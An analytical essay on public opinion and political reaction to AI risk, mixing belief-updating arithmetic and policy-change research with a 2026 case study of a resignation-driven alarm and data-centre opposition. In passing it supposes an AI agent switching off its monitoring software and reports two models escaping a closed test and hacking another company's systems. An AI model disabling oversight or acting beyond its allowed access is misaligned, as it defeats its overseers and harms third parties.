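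Coincidence can sometimes help turn private worry into collective action. On the first day of Russia's February 1917 uprising, rumours of a food shortage brought people in Petrograd out to queue. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Nobody had planned for these groups to be in the streets together, but within four days the Tsar had fallen.

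Worry about AI is spread across the United States, and most of the people who share it have no regular reason to meet. In Leipzig in 1989, residents who lost their fear of protesting knew they could join the next Monday demonstration. Americans who become alarmed about AI may not know of anywhere to go, unless someone plans to build a data centre nearby and the council has scheduled a hearing.

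## Whether the less informed react more strongly to bad news

Premise 3 is that the less people know about AI beforehand, the more their views will change when bad news arrives. The mathematics of belief updating only partly supports this, because the size of the change depends more on how firmly people hold their view than on whether they underestimate the risk. Premise 5, that institutions can't absorb so much pressure at once, has more evidence, since political scientists have measured how governments respond to pressure over many decades.

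### Low estimates and weakly held ones

Suppose Nadia and Owen both put the chance of a serious AI incident in any six-month period at 5%, but Nadia is guessing from a few headlines and Owen is sure of his figure. Statisticians can write such a belief as Beta(*a*, *b*), as if the person had already watched *a* periods with an incident and *b* without one. The person's estimate is then *a* / (*a* + *b*). Nadia's belief is Beta(1, 19), as if she had watched 20 periods, and Owen's is Beta(10, 190), as if he had watched 200.

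When a serious incident happens, each of them adds one to a. Nadia's estimate rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%, and Owen's to 11/201, or about 5.5%. They started from the same estimate and saw the same event, but hers rose nearly ten times as much.

A low starting point makes much less difference. Someone with a loosely held estimate of 50%, written Beta(10, 10), would move to 11/21, or about 52.4%, which is about half as far as Nadia moved but five times as far as Owen did. A survey showing that the public expects too little from AI therefore doesn't show that its expectations will change quickly. To learn that, pollsters would also have to ask people how sure they are.

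How much people know is also separate from how sure they are. Owen may be sure because he has studied AI for years, or because he is stubborn. Specialists disagree by about twenty years over when AI will outdo skilled professionals, so someone who has read all of them should probably be unsure of any date. News could change her estimate a lot because she is well informed.

Ignorance has a clearer effect when people miss a series of events and then hear about all of them together. Suppose one incident occurs in each of five periods, and Priya and Nadia both start with an estimate of 5%. Priya follows the news, so her estimate rises to 9.5%, 13.6%, 17.4%, 20.8% and finally 24%. Nadia hears nothing and takes the silence as good news, so her estimate drifts down to 4%. When she learns about all five incidents, it jumps to 24% in a day. Her estimate changes much more suddenly than Priya's, as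 premise 3 predicts, but she ends up no more alarmed.

### People who miss the news or its meaning

Nadia can react only to news that reaches her and that she understands. If one in ten people like her notices an incident and sees why it matters, their average estimate will rise by only about 0.45 points. If everyone in a group of people like Owen notices it, their average will rise slightly more.

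People who understand AI better can react more strongly to bad news about it. If news broke that an AI agent had switched off the software monitoring it, someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database would probably take this for an ordinary computer fault, while an engineer who knows that nobody programmed the agent to do it might be alarmed.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller (1992) built a theory of public opinion on such differences in attention. *Testing the RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, explains that in this theory people must first receive a message and then accept it. Those who follow politics closely are much more likely to receive it. But Zaller also held that people react critically to a message only as far as their knowledge allows, so the least attentive are the easiest to persuade once a message reaches them.

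These two tendencies pull in opposite directions. The percentages below are invented to show how they combine.

| Attention to politics | Accept the warning if they receive it | Receive and accept a quiet warning | Receive and accept a warning few can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% × 80% = 8% | 90% × 80% = 72% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% × 60% = 30% | 95% × 60% = 57% |
| High | 20% | 90% × 20% = 18% | 100% × 20% = 20% |

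The least attentive people change their views least after a warning that few people hear, and most after one that almost everyone hears. Premise 3 could therefore be false for most AI news but true for a disaster. The acceptance rates may not apply to AI, though, because the people who scored highest on the Future of Life Institute's quiz were also the most worried about extinction. They might readily accept a new warning, but their concern would have less room to grow.

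Whether people accept a message also depends on party cues, the signals politicians give about where their party stands. A Republican who follows politics closely knows that President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and can discount the next one. One who follows it less may hear about an AI disaster and the party's explanation of it on the same evening. If leaders of both parties called the disaster serious, the opinions of inattentive voters in both parties would probably shift in the same direction. If the leaders disagreed, many of those voters would hear mainly their own party's account, and the country might divide instead of rising up.

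In a later paper, Zaller still described opinion as largely led from the top, but he added that politicians find some attitudes harder to shape, including those of "nature of the times" voters, who judge a government by how life is going. A bookkeeper who has lost her job to AI can tell that something is wrong without hearing it from a politician.

Evidence from before the autumn of 2026 suggests that warnings about extinction mostly failed to reach the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found very little search interest in "AI extinction", despite well-publicised open letters and an international summit.

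Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, those about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also point out that people underestimate exponential growth. Someone who expected the first four months' gain to repeat every four months would predict a ninefold increase, whereas McGuire's estimates imply a 256-fold one. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and they tested messages, not reactions to an actual disaster. Unprompted awareness has risen sharply since then, so extinction may now seem less remote.

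### Why small events can cause great alarm

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly people react to an accident. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people fear a hazard more if it is unfamiliar or if they picture it causing a catastrophe they couldn't control, a factor he called dread. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) discusses signal value, which is how much an event suggests about dangers still to come. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may kill nobody and still frighten a whole country if people conclude that the scientists have lost control.

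Events other than accidents can also have high signal value. When an official resigns for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding the risks. Even a reassuring statement can alarm them. If regulators say that a chemical in the water is less dangerous than other everyday risks, people may conclude that the regulators don't care who gets hurt. An AI company could expect a similar response if it answered a serious incident by pointing out that cars kill more people.

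Evidence of concealment can make well-informed people react as strongly as less informed people. Owen's confidence rests on 190 quiet periods. If a resignation convinces him that companies were hiding incidents, he may give his whole record a tenth of its former weight, which turns Beta(10, 190) into Beta(1, 19). The next incident would then raise his estimate to 9.5%, as it did Nadia's, despite his years of study.

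News also changes as people pass it on. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends can strengthen or weaken a warning, a process Kasperson and his co-authors call the social amplification of risk. Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts, dramatic details and powerful symbols tend to increase alarm. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. An incident at one AI company could damage its rivals in the same way.

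Radon gas in homes and smoking are serious, well-documented risks, yet they caused rather little public concern in the 1980s. Familiarity can also keep concern low. Driving, for example, feels safe because most car journeys end safely. Hundreds of uneventful conversations with a chatbot may likewise reassure people about AI, even though they are weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

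Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it could ever predict public reactions. Their list of possible later effects includes rioting and sabotage, but also apathy. The framework helps explain why a minor AI incident might cause enormous alarm, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

### How slow governments come to act suddenly

Policy can change abruptly even if nobody is surprised. Suppose two countries have equally well-informed voters, and the strictness of AI law they want rises by one point a month, on some scale, for five years. If one country's legislature acts whenever the law falls five points behind public opinion, it will pass twelve modest laws. If the other's waits until the gap is 30 points, it will pass two sweeping laws, each after two and a half years without a new law.

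American pensions followed the second pattern. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, describe how Congress made only two very minor changes to Social Security between 1939 and 1950, even though presidents asked for reform, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. The law that passed in 1950 raised benefits by 77%. Spending on the programme had grown by 3% in the previous financial year, but grew by 25% in the next and 37% in the year after that.

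The researchers compare this to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds, and then they slip. In politics, the friction is anything that makes agreement difficult, such as the need for both houses of Congress and the president to approve a law. They tested the idea with a statistic called kurtosis, which is high when most changes are tiny and a few are huge.

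| What changed | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 3 |
| Election results, share prices and news coverage | 6 |
| Hearings, laws, executive orders and specialist coverage of Congress | 23 |
| Federal budgets | 72 |

Votes, then, tend to shift much more smoothly than budgets. The order within the groups is less clear, because hearings had a higher kurtosis than laws, even though it is easier to hold a hearing than to pass a law, while a second method put laws ahead. Kurtosis is also very sensitive to a few extreme values, and Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate about how best to measure such jumps. The general pattern isn't limited to the United States. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports long stability and occasional large changes in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Baumgartner (2009) found that, in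 each country studied, the institutions where decisions are hardest to reach also change in the sharpest bursts.

Friction may not be the only cause. Jones and colleagues warn that bandwagons and fads produce the same statistical pattern, so the budget figures alone can't distinguish the effects of slow institutions from those of people copying one another.

Lawmakers' own inattention also contributes. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, simulated decision-makers who watched five indicators of a problem. When they gave all five equal weight, their decisions followed a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 2.94. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. Real politicians who focus on one indicator let mistakes build up elsewhere, then overcorrect when they can no longer ignore them. Policymakers already had plenty of information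 pointing to problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but it took photographs of abuse there to make them pay attention to it.

Once a government starts to act, it may go further than the original problem requires. Opponents may block a modest proposal but support action when pressure is strong, so resistance falls just as demand rises. Jones and Baumgartner point out that constant resistance would only make every response a little smaller. Falling resistance could plausibly lead to the hasty law that McGuire fears.

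But policy can change greatly without upheaval. Congress debated the 1950 pension law, and President Truman signed it enthusiastically. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) covers 3,581 yearly changes in US spending and shows that the largest 5% of increases and the largest 5% of cuts were spread fairly evenly between 1947 and 2009. Americans lived through most of them without unrest. Premise 5 holds only if institutions fail under pressure, but these studies mainly show them responding late and then all at once.

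The kind of harm AI does could affect how abruptly governments respond. Baumgartner and Epp found 26 of these extreme changes in disaster relief and none in Social Security. Even Social Security's growth after 1950 evidently fell short of their cut-off. Hurricanes vary a lot from year to year, while the number of pensioners changes slowly. A run of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would be more like hurricanes, and a gradual decline in office work would be more like an ageing population.

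### Events that break a deadlock

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to exploit or contain the event.

Some events also lead to laws. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the damage was plain to see, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Birkland found that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and politicians were already deeply divided. An AI agent that escaped its developers'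 control might have even less visible effects, and the American parties have begun to divide over AI.

Media coverage seems to matter most when it surges. *Media Storms and US Congressional Hearings* (Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2016) examined American news and hearings from 1996 to 2006 and found that the effect of coverage on Congress depended on whether there was a "media storm", a sudden, large increase in attention to one topic. Ten AI stories in a week might therefore have more effect than the same ten spread over a year.

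Birkland (2018) cautions against assuming that such events speed up policy. They give campaigners better arguments, but someone still needs a proposal ready and enough votes to pass it.

### Alarm that fades

Public alarm may also fade before a government acts. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem exists for some time before the public suddenly discovers it. People are alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it quickly, but become discouraged or bored once they realise what a solution would require of them. Their attention then moves to another issue, although the problem may be no closer to a solution.

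With AI, people might see the drawbacks of a strict law when it threatened tools they use at work. If alarm halved every three months after an incident and Congress needed nine months to pass a law, only an eighth of the alarm would remain by the final vote. That rate is plausible, since mentions of immigration in Gallup's surveys fell even faster in the spring of 2026. Slow institutions can therefore prevent a sudden reaction, but they can also let pressure for one build. Which happens depends partly on whether new incidents keep renewing the alarm.

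When the public loses interest in an issue, government activity on it doesn't fall back to its earlier level. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, including welfare and transport, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. Once an agency exists, its staff and the people it serves have reasons to defend it.

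Support can also last after attention fades. Resources for the Future, an American research organisation, found that during the 1970s people largely stopped listing pollution among the biggest problems but continued to support environmental protection. Clifford and Lowe (1980), in *The Countryside in 1980*, reported much the same in Britain. A burst of alarm about AI could likewise lead to a permanent regulator, even if the public later rarely thought about AI.

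### Ignorance, surprise and delay

The argument depends more on institutional delay than on public ignorance. Even if every voter understood AI perfectly, policy would still change in jumps if Congress remained just as slow. If Congress adjusted the law every few months, less pressure for change would build up before a shock, even with poorly informed voters, though frightened legislators could still overreact.

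Surprise helps determine when public reaction jumps, and informed people can be surprised too, especially if someone has hidden the facts from them. Ignorance adds most to the reaction when an event is too big to miss, because people who haven't followed the subject then have the most to learn at once. When an event is smaller, ignorance is more likely to keep them from reacting.

Ignorance could still matter indirectly by causing the delay. Voters who don't know about a problem don't press anyone to solve it, so the gap between the law and what they would want if they knew keeps growing. But this explains little about the United States in 2026, where most voters already wanted AI regulation but gave it low priority.

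If enough of the states' many AI bills become law, they may release some of the pressure in American politics, as small earthquakes do along a fault. This could reduce the risk of sudden upheaval even if the public learns nothing more about AI. A federal ban on state regulation, with no national standards to replace it, would prevent that release and make a sudden change in federal law more likely later.

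## The alarm of September 2026 as a test

In September 2026, a warning that AI might kill everyone reached far more people than any earlier warning of its kind. Pollsters had asked Americans about AI shortly beforehand, so the month is a rough test of whether people who know little about AI change their minds suddenly after alarming news. Politicians and companies reacted quickly, but public opinion shifted by a few points at most, judging by the few survey questions that pollsters repeated.

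### A resignation and its audience

In July, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test and hacked into another company's systems. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, as Lichtenberg reported.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios described him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Within about two days his warning had 142 million views on the social network X alone.

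More senior people had said much the same before. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon drew about 23 times as many views as Leike and 140 times as many as Sharma, although X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several.

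Several of Coxon's former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two of its safety researchers, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

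By the next afternoon, politicians from both American parties had joined in. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. More surprisingly, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had been one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for several countries to sign a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.

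### What governments and companies had done by December

Within a week, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development, and The Express Tribune carried a report on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body.

President Trump was slower and less consistent. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September he and a group of companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord is less specifically about extinction than its name suggests. On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner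 reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He had evidently accepted light oversight of AI.

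The accord set deadlines in December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave at any time. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of voters supported the stricter approach of requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

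In November, Amodei proposed legally requiring the companies to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, to have evaluators working inside their laboratories, and to submit to government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself.

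The most drastic demand came on 12 November, when Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

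Politicians, companies and lawyers were the main actors. There seems to have been no march of tens of thousands over AI extinction risk in the United States or Britain between September and early December.

Coxon's post explains only part of what followed. The July incident had already alarmed Washington, an election was approaching, and industry leaders had their own reasons for wanting common rules. Officials may also have begun work on the accord before he resigned, since three weeks is a short time to negotiate one with several large companies.

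### What changed in the polls

Finding out whether the warning worried people requires asking the same question before and after it. Three American surveys come close to doing this.

Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society every month or so for Reuters, which reported the results in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions about what AI would be able to do.

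| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (19–23 March) | 53% (released 30 September) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) | +3 |
| Morning Consult: AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% (11–23 August) | 44% (17–24 September) | +5 |

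In March, Quinnipiac finished interviewing a week before it published its results. If it kept to that schedule in September, it interviewed people about two weeks after Coxon's post. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% in both polls. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change between the polls is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points, so the true change in the share expecting more harm probably lies between a fall of 6.7 points and a rise of 2.7.

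Opinion had moved much further before the alarm. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll shows that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, or about a point a month. At that rate, it would have passed 60% by September. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers worried that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In 2026, Gallup found that 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to cut jobs, up from 62% a year earlier.

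However, a six-month interval could hide a fall over the summer and a rebound in September, so Reuters' August survey is a better baseline in this respect. Reuters reported a new high in September, though it had been asking the question only since March. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two surveys of about 1,277 people each would differ by three points or more about one time in nine.

In the same survey, 69% said they had followed reports of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If the whole three-point rise came from that group, opinion within it moved by only about four points. This is a problem for premise 3 because it rules out the simplest explanation for the weak reaction, that few people were following the news.

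The five-point rise in expectations of a Nobel-level discovery is the clearest of the three changes, because Morning Consult's samples were so large. But it concerns what AI can do, and some people may welcome a machine that makes great discoveries. The many reports of AI progress that autumn could have caused the rise even without Coxon.

None of the three questions was about extinction, the danger Coxon was warning about. Someone could read his post, conclude that AI might kill everyone in the 2030s, and still tell Quinnipiac that AI does more good than harm in their daily life. So fear of extinction could have risen a lot without showing up in these answers, and there are some hints in other polls that it did.

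YouGov found that concern about extinction had grown among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but much of the increase may have come before Coxon resigned. After its survey of 18–21 September for The Economist, YouGov also reported that concerns were "rising quickly". Concerns were already common in the spring, when YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16% mostly or entirely positive.

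Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, less than a week after the resignation. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Without an earlier survey using the same wording, these figures can't show whether opinion had changed. Opinion also depended on the expected consequences of a pause. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that respondents were divided over whether slowing down was acceptable if the US might fall behind other countries.

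Concern had less room to grow in Britain. In December 2025, YouGov had found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. In the week of the September warnings, YouGov reported that Britons were increasingly worried about AI's impact. If the extra worry was about extinction, it probably came more from somewhat concerned people becoming very concerned than from people thinking about the danger for the first time.

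### Whether the worry lasted

Mismatched questions can easily produce a false trend in polls about the pace of AI development. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and in late July it found that 63% did. But the May answers add up to 100% and the July answers to only 89%, so the July figures evidently count people who were unsure in the total. Without them, the July figure is 63 / 89, or 71%, the same as in May.

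Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of respondents said "too fast" in the October survey by the Associated Press and NORC. This looks like a decline after the alarm if compared with May, but like no change if compared with July. A different organisation ran the October survey with a different sample, so it is poor evidence for either a decline or stability.

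The October results show that discontent with the government was still widespread a month after Coxon's post, with 67% of adults disapproving of how Trump was handling AI. In a separate Reuters/Ipsos survey, most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

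In Britain, the alarm doesn't seem to have changed people's habits much. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in late October that half of Britons used AI every week. They were especially concerned about privacy and trust, which have little to do with extinction.

By November, worry about AI may have faded, held steady or grown slightly. It was rarely a reason to vote. But AI had been a low priority before September too, so its low rank in November is not evidence that concern had risen and then collapsed.

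### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that a backlash against data centres had made people more receptive to a warning about the companies building them. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google, and there was still little opposition to them in 2024. By September 2026, most Americans opposed having one nearby.

This may explain why 2026 differed from 2023, but it is less useful for explaining why September differed from the spring. In March, nearly six months before Coxon resigned, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed a local data centre. If that opposition was enough to prepare people, the employees' letter in July should have benefited from it too. The July incident probably did more to prepare the audience for talk of extinction, because AI systems had now done something like what the warnings described.

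Support from current AI researchers is another possible reason. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about a quarter of Politico's respondents thought that these leaders warned of human extinction as marketing, to make their products look powerful. A junior employee who has just given up his job is harder to suspect of marketing. Hubinger was still employed at Anthropic, but he had little to gain by announcing that his employer had no plan.

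But insiders don't persuade everyone. In the first round of research for *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which fits YouGov's finding that only liberals had become more worried about extinction. The July letter is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because over a thousand insiders backed it, many of them far better known than Coxon, and it never had the same effect. The researchers who endorsed Coxon's account may have helped keep it in the news, but his post had already begun to spread when they responded.

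Coxon's post may also have spread partly by luck. Lichtenberg raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible, and notes that something as trivial as an algorithm's timing can decide which post starts one. A small difference in how often people share a post can greatly change the size of its audience. Suppose two posts each begin with 100,000 views. If every 100 views of the first lead to 90 more through sharing, its total will be 100,000 / (1 − 0.9), or one million, the size of Sharma's audience. For the second to reach 142 million, every 100 views would have to lead to about 99.93 more, a rate only about 11% higher.

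Real posts don't spread at a constant rate, and newspapers and broadcasters helped spread this one. But the arithmetic shows why Coxon's huge audience is weak evidence that public interest in extinction had grown 140-fold since February. A modest increase and some luck could have been enough. If so, another post might easily have set off the same alarm a few weeks earlier or later.

Most likely, the July incident and the anger about data centres made people a little more willing to share a warning, chance helped decide which warning spread, and the endorsements made it harder for politicians to dismiss. None of this required the public to be ignorant. Awareness of the danger had been rising before August, and the people who spread Coxon's post may well already have been worried.

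### How far the reaction went

The September alarm didn't clearly reach even the first level on the scale of outcomes, which runs from a shift in opinion to violence. That level requires a lasting change of at least ten points, and the largest change among the three repeated questions was five. A bigger shift in fear of extinction remains possible. The Existential Risk Observatory's August survey would be a good baseline for measuring it, since it was completed shortly before the alarm.

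The more severe outcomes did not happen either. AI did not cause an electoral shock in November. The signed accord was voluntary, so it did not impose a binding halt on AI work. There was no multi-industry work stoppage over AI, and Coxon's post doesn't seem to have set off a wave of attacks.

Politicians and companies changed their positions more than the public did, at least in what they said. This is weak evidence against premise 5, that institutions cannot absorb sudden pressure, because the pressure in September came mostly from statements and online views, and leaders answered it mostly with promises. Mass unemployment would be harder to answer with promises.

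It is also only one episode. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the American public is close to turning suddenly against AI. Suppose also that a warning this prominent would move opinion by ten points 30% of the time if the public is close to turning, and 5% of the time if it isn't. Seeing no such shift should then lower their estimate from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%. Anyone who found the upheaval argument plausible in August could reasonably still find it plausible in December. The argument's supporters can also point out that premise 2 is about events that prove the danger is real, whereas Coxon issued a warning.

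A comparison with 2023 does not fully support either side. Far fewer Americans connected AI with extinction that year, yet Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points, far more than any of the repeated questions moved in 2026. But Lichtenberg found no earlier warning that had drawn as immediate a response from both parties as the one in 2026. The larger shift in opinion therefore came when people knew less, as premise 3 predicts, but politicians responded faster when people knew more. This may be partly because people in 2023 were reacting to ChatGPT, a new product they could try, and politicians in 2026 could see that many of their voters were already worried.

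## Reactions to data centres, job losses and AI leaders

Americans took more forceful action over AI in the spring of 2026 than they did after Coxon's warning in September. Local campaigners held up data centres worth billions of dollars, and in April attackers struck the homes of a city councillor and the head of OpenAI. If Premise 3 is right, such reactions should come mainly from people who knew little about AI and then had a shock. Most of the evidence points to other causes, though missing information contributed to the opposition to data centres.

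### How opposition to data centres grew

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, huge buildings full of computers that need a constant supply of electricity. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 of these projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. That is roughly as much as in all of 2025. The total includes both abandoned and delayed projects, so it doesn't show how much computing power AI companies will end up without. But Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that cancellations alone reached a record that quarter.

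The issue seems to have become national in February and March. According to Fortune (2026), the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) describes two visits to Washington. In February, she heard complaints that policymakers were too paralysed to act on AI; in late March, she found them "scrambling" to design an agenda. In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans but found it rising faster than any other.

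The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in June and July. Quinnipiac had already found 65% opposed in March, so most Americans may have been opposed earlier than Annenberg's figures suggest. The two pollsters asked different questions, and only Annenberg's surveys show a change.

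Politicians responded through the ordinary legislative process. State legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centres, according to Data Center Watch. A statewide ban would have been drastic, but the legislature coped with public pressure by debating the bill and narrowly rejecting it.

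### What the opponents knew

Only 8% of people who opposed data centres said they knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), so few of them can have been complaining about noise they had heard themselves. This does not show that they opposed data centres because they knew little about them. In the same poll, 49% of people supported a moratorium on building data centres, 16% opposed one and 27% had no preference.

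Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys while views of AI's overall effect on the country held steady, so the rise did not come from people changing their minds about AI. Opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, compared with 57% among those 65 and over. The under-30s had also heard the most about AI of any age group. Young people differ from older people in many other ways, such as how much they worry about finding work, so this doesn't show that hearing about AI turned them against data centres. Still, if the opponents were simply the people who had heard least about AI, one would expect opposition to be lowest among the under-30s.

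The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that many organisers understood the technology well enough to explain the difference between open-loop cooling, which keeps drawing in fresh water, and closed-loop cooling, which recycles it, and had still decided that the project wasn't worth having. This is one commentator's account, not a survey of organisers. It also says that other opponents exaggerated the water use, since some newer data centres use less water than a nearby golf course.

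Better information about water would probably not have changed much, because many residents were concerned about who would pay for the new power lines and substations that data centres can require. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said of the cost, "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Someone can hold that view, rightly or wrongly, without an opinion on whether AI will outdo skilled professionals.

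Opponents may have known less about the benefits. Microsoft expected to pay Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of around 28,000 people, about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026, or about $700 per resident. That could visibly improve schools and roads, and some opponents might reasonably change sides on learning of it. But generous offers can backfire, according to the newsletter, because people who already distrust a company may think it is trying to buy their consent.

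### Secrecy agreements

Companies often required local officials to sign agreements that barred them from disclosing the developer's name, the project's size or how much electricity it would use. Details leaked through contractors and workers, and rumours spread while officials stayed silent. By the time the facts came out, many residents had decided that the council and the company were secretly working together.

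Residents could have reached that conclusion by sensible reasoning. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a proposed data centre is a bad deal for their town, and that companies keep 80% of bad deals secret but only 40% of good ones. When they learn that officials have signed a secrecy agreement, they should raise the chance of a bad deal to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. If companies demanded secrecy for every project, residents would learn nothing from the agreement and the figure should stay at 30%. Gradient Flow suggests that companies did use the agreements more or less routinely. Residents had no way to know that, so they may have reasoned sensibly and still been wrong about the particular deal.

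Past experience made the distrust worse. Wisconsin had given the electronics manufacturer Foxconn substantial public support in return for a promise of 13,000 jobs, and Foxconn created closer to 1,000. A new developer had no part in that deal but was asking the same people to believe a similar promise.

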